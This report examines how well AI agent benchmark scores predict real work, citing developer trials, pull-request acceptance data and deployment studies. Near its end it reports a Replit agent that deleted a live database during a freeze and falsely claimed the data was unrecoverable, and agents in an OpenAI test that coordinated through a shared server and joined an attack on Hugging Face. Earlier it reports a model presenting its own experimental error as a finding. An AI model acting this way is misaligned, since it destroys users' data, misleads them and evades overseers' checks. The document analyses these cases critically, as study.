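In its November launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 49.1% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro, about twice its FrontierCode score, but FrontierCode also has different tasks, shorter instructions and partial credit for quality.

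Cognition built the test and also competes on it. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises a score of 50.0% on version 1.1 for SWE-2, which Cognition made by training Kimi K3 further. If that training had merely fitted the model to version 1.1, SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on the new version's tasks. Instead, it grew slightly, from 5.8 points to 6.2. This rough check for favouritism is mildly reassuring, although Cognition wrote both versions.

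Outsiders can't easily check the rest, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. Epoch AI reviews other organisations' benchmarks, and its review, *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives the verdict "Not enough info". The most useful missing evidence would be a blind review like METR's, with maintainers judging a sample of the agents' changes without knowing how the criteria had scored them.

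A human baseline would help too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers had found subtle faults in the original. One of Cognition's AI agents also found a security hole in a merged change. Some working engineers would presumably fail these criteria on a first attempt too, so a score of 45.5% doesn't show that an agent is worse than they are.

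### Epoch AI grades its own replacements

Experts can also review work for which no automatic test exists. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers describes trying to get agents to do his job in February 2026. The agents failed every task. In the autumn, Epoch expanded the idea to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and planning research. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

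In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded the models' work by the standards they apply to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is not a 65% pass rate, because they would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

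In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The mistake would be easy to miss in a well-written report, and a grader that only checked whether the experiment had run would not catch it. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

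Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Hong and colleagues say Epoch now partly automates this work. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test useful for tracking progress but lowers the average, so 65% understates how much of Epoch's ordinary work an agent can do.

Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. With so few tasks, that lead may not hold for other work, but an employer would want to know about it and could not have learned of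 it from the index.

### Disagreement, expense and changing standards

Experts disagree with one another. METR measured this disagreement and adjusted for it, while FrontierCode avoids it during grading by applying the same written criteria to every agent, which makes comparisons steadier. But if a maintainer was unusually strict when writing a blocker, that strictness counts against every agent in every run, and rerunning the test won't reveal the problem.

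Expert time is also expensive. Epoch acknowledges that its tasks take more work to grade than those in most benchmarks, which helps explain why it has so few tasks. Grading with language models would be cheaper, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. FrontierCode reduces this risk by having its model graders judge one narrow criterion at a time and relying mainly on tests to check correctness.

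METR expects that maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more code. If agents do most of a project's maintenance, its maintainers might care less about whether the code is pleasant for a person to read and more about whether its tests catch mistakes. An acceptance rate from 2026 would then be a poor guide to what maintainers accept in 2028, even for the same agent.

A company that already has reviewers can avoid much of the expense by using its own standards and code. If the reviewers assess 50 passing changes from an agent without knowing who wrote them, the acceptance rate will have a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an agent whose passing changes are usually accepted from one whose passing changes are usually sent back, but not to rank similar agents. Including some changes by the company's own engineers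 would show how often the reviewers send back good human work.

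## Agents observed in real work

A direct test of whether benchmark scores predict results in use would give the same agents both a benchmark and real work. Epoch AI came close when Hong tested six models on a small set of tasks from Epoch's own work, but that sample is too small to settle the question. Most field studies measure something else, such as how long people take with AI's help, whether projects accept agents' code, or how companies supervise their agents.

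### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. Each developer listed real issues they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. If METR had simply counted finished tasks, AI could have raised the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

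The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The measured slowdown has a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best.

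Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of over 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't conflict with the slowdown. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can produce a working fix, while the trial tested whether someone who could already write the fix would finish sooner with AI help. Becker and colleagues call the slowdown "some evidence" that AI is less capable in use than benchmarks suggest. They warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help much more.

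METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but it calls the new data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks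 that AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

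METR's newest study design gives every participant AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and all of them tried to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model produced a clear gain, but the pilot covered only one task, and its result is as easy to measure as a benchmark score.

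### More code without more finished work

The gap between felt and measured speed in the first trial is a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people estimated the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

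*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The increase in completed work items was small enough to be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

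Code review offset much of the gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. SWE-bench covers writing code, which agents have made faster, but not the review that now delays the work.

### Agent-written changes on GitHub

Coding agents leave a public record when they submit pull requests on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests from five agents, identified by signs such as a bot account's name. The later version in *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 pull requests.

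The share of pull requests that projects accept depends heavily on which ones the researchers count. The table's first column comes from the original AIDev paper and covers projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). The second uses counts from Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) for projects with more than 100 stars. The third comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which includes only closed pull requests that someone other than the submitter had reviewed or commented on.

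| Submitted by | All, over 500 stars | All, over 100 stars | Closed, with outside attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 68.0% |
| People | 76.8% | 76.4% | – |

Codex's rate is below the human rate in the first column and above it in the second. Copilot ranks last in the first two columns but ahead of Devin in the third. The first two columns count open pull requests as not accepted, and about 30% of Copilot's were still open in the first column's data. Rankings can also change with the sample. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects were more likely to merge Claude's changes than Cursor's, the reverse of their order in the second and third columns.

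The way each agent submits its work may explain part of the difference. Copilot opens a pull request before it has finished the job, so its failures are recorded. Russo (2026) points out in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit through the account of the developer who launched them. That developer can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, which keeps it out of the dataset.

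Acceptance also varies with the type of work. Projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of people's. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests but 7.8% of people's, which raises Codex's overall acceptance rate. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found lower acceptance for new features and bug fixes than for maintenance work. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are bug fixes, so its scores mostly reflect work that projects accept less often.

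The original AIDev paper contrasts the pull request acceptance rates it found with the scores above 70% that the best agents had reached on SWE-bench Verified. The contrast is only suggestive, because the agents, tasks and projects all differ. The dataset also records which product wrote each pull request but not which model the product used, so researchers can't match a pull request to a benchmark score.

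### Why acceptance is not correctness

Many of the agents' changes were accepted without any visible sign of careful review, which makes a high acceptance rate weaker evidence of quality. Russo found that 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only 39.7% of all the agents' pull requests received a review or comment from another account. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent changes were merged by the submitter, compared with 57.6% of merged human changes.

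*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 manually checked merged changes showed no feedback or edits from a reviewer. Almost all the visible human involvement was in changes by Copilot and Devin. Only one of Codex's 167 changes showed any. Some developers may have checked the code on their own computers first, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes meant to speed up slow code and found that the tests in most of the merged ones also pass on the old, slow version, so those tests can't show that the change worked. Rejection doesn't reliably show that a change failed, either. In a pilot for the same study, about a quarter of the rejected changes that the researchers ran again did deliver the promised improvement.

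How agents' pull requests are handled depends on the project as well as the agent. Russo estimates that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long these pull requests wait for a decision, even after allowing for the agent and the type of change. Rejection rates also vary more between projects for agents' work than for people's. An agent's acceptance rate therefore partly reflects which projects its users work on.

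The code's later history is a better test than the merge. Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days, looking for commits that undid work in the file each change had altered most.

| Written by | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the results for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. These differences don't show that Codex writes better code than people or that Devin writes worse code, because users choose which tasks to give each agent, and some changes, such as those to documentation, seldom need undoing. The method searches later commit messages for words such as "revert", so it misses rewrites whose messages don't use such words. As described, it would also count the reversal of somebody else's change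 to the same file.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code-checking program on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code. One study reviewed in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that agents' code disappeared from projects at about the same rate as people's but was corrected roughly one and a half times as often. Another found that people do about 83% of the later maintenance on files that AI wrote, so some of this code may survive because people keep repairing it.

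### Customer service and other deployed agents

Customer service has no public record like GitHub's. A company can report the share of requests that its agent "resolved", but the figure depends on how the company defines the word. If a request counts as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for a person, a customer who gives up counts as a success. Customers' own judgments are no more reliable, since the people who played customers for Zhou and colleagues were satisfied with most of the conversations that failed tau-bench's grader. A company could check its database afterwards, as tau-bench does, but somebody would first have to work out the right outcome for each request. A resolution rate is therefore comparable to a tau-bench pass rate only if both use the same definition of success.

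For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in regular use or in a pilot. About 40% of the surveyed agents mainly served outside customers, and 52% served the company's own employees. Several teams had started with employees because mistakes did less harm there and an expert was readily available.

Most teams gave their agents little freedom. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. The original tau-bench allows 30 actions without a person stepping in. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had also set the order of the work in advance. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing the medical need and identifying risks, always in that order. Another investigates faults in a company's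 systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the systems. Agents that deal with outside customers had especially tight limits, such as a fixed set of documents to search and a person's approval at critical points.

Because of these limits, the agent tested in a benchmark may differ from the one a company runs. An agent that fails half of tau3-bench's banking tasks might do well if it only had to find the right document for an employee. An agent with a high score could perform poorly in a fixed workflow designed around an older model. Some teams in the study keep old models running because their instructions and tools don't work properly with newer ones.

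Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They used feedback from users and comparisons between live versions. One team said that its clients' tools and dialogue differed too much for a standard test. Another team, in insurance, learns of mistakes only when they cause a financial loss or delay a patient's approval.

The interviews and survey covered systems that had already reached real users. They largely left out companies that tried an agent and abandoned it, so the study is better evidence of how teams make agents usable than of how often they succeed. It dates from 2025, and some teams may have since loosened the limits on their agents.

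### How checking hides failures

About three quarters of the surveyed teams that answered a question on evaluation had people check the agent's work. Such checks can make an unreliable agent useful. Suppose an employee takes 30 minutes to write a letter, and an agent drafts 100 letters, of which 20 contain a serious mistake. The employee checks each draft in five minutes, catches 18 of the 20 bad ones and rewrites them by hand. Checking and rewriting take 1,040 minutes, while writing all 100 letters by hand would take 3,000.

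The time saved depends on how quickly the employee can check a draft. If each check took 25 minutes, the same work would take 3,040 minutes, slightly longer than writing every letter by hand. The agent's pass rate is 80% in both cases. Slow checking probably also contributed to the results of METR's first trial and to the delays that Chen and Stratton observed.

Customers in this example receive two bad letters out of 100, so complaints suggest an error rate of 2% or less, although the agent's rate is 20%. A manager who saw only the complaints might stop the checks, and the number of bad letters would rise tenfold. To measure the agent's failure rate, the company has to record how often employees correct the drafts.

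Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study have experts check only some of the answers. A second model rates its confidence in each answer, and experts review the low-confidence ones and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is the only way to find out how often the high-confidence answers are wrong.

### What an incident can establish

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones.

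This case shows that an agent with access to a live database could destroy it despite written instructions. One example is enough for a company to decide that instructions alone are not a safeguard. The case is weaker evidence about why the agent did it. The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked", but a language model can write a plausible account of its actions without any record of what led to them.

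The case also doesn't show how often such deletions happen, because nobody has published how often Replit's agent had similar access and did no harm. One deletion in 1,000 sessions would make the product unusable for most companies, while one in ten million might be a smaller risk than employing people. Collecting more reports would not establish the rate, because the number of articles reflects how newsworthy a failure was. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) and other coverage of the same event. Lemkin described his experience publicly as it happened, but a company that restores a backup or corrects a wrong refund has little reason to tell anyone.

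Incidents can also reveal kinds of failure that a pass rate would miss. Russo describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way to leave one another messages on a shared server. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. An automatic grader scored each agent on its own task while the agents coordinated through the server. 700 out of 1,200 is not a failure rate for agents in general, because the test ran with reduced safeguards. The agents also influenced one another, so the incident was closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones.
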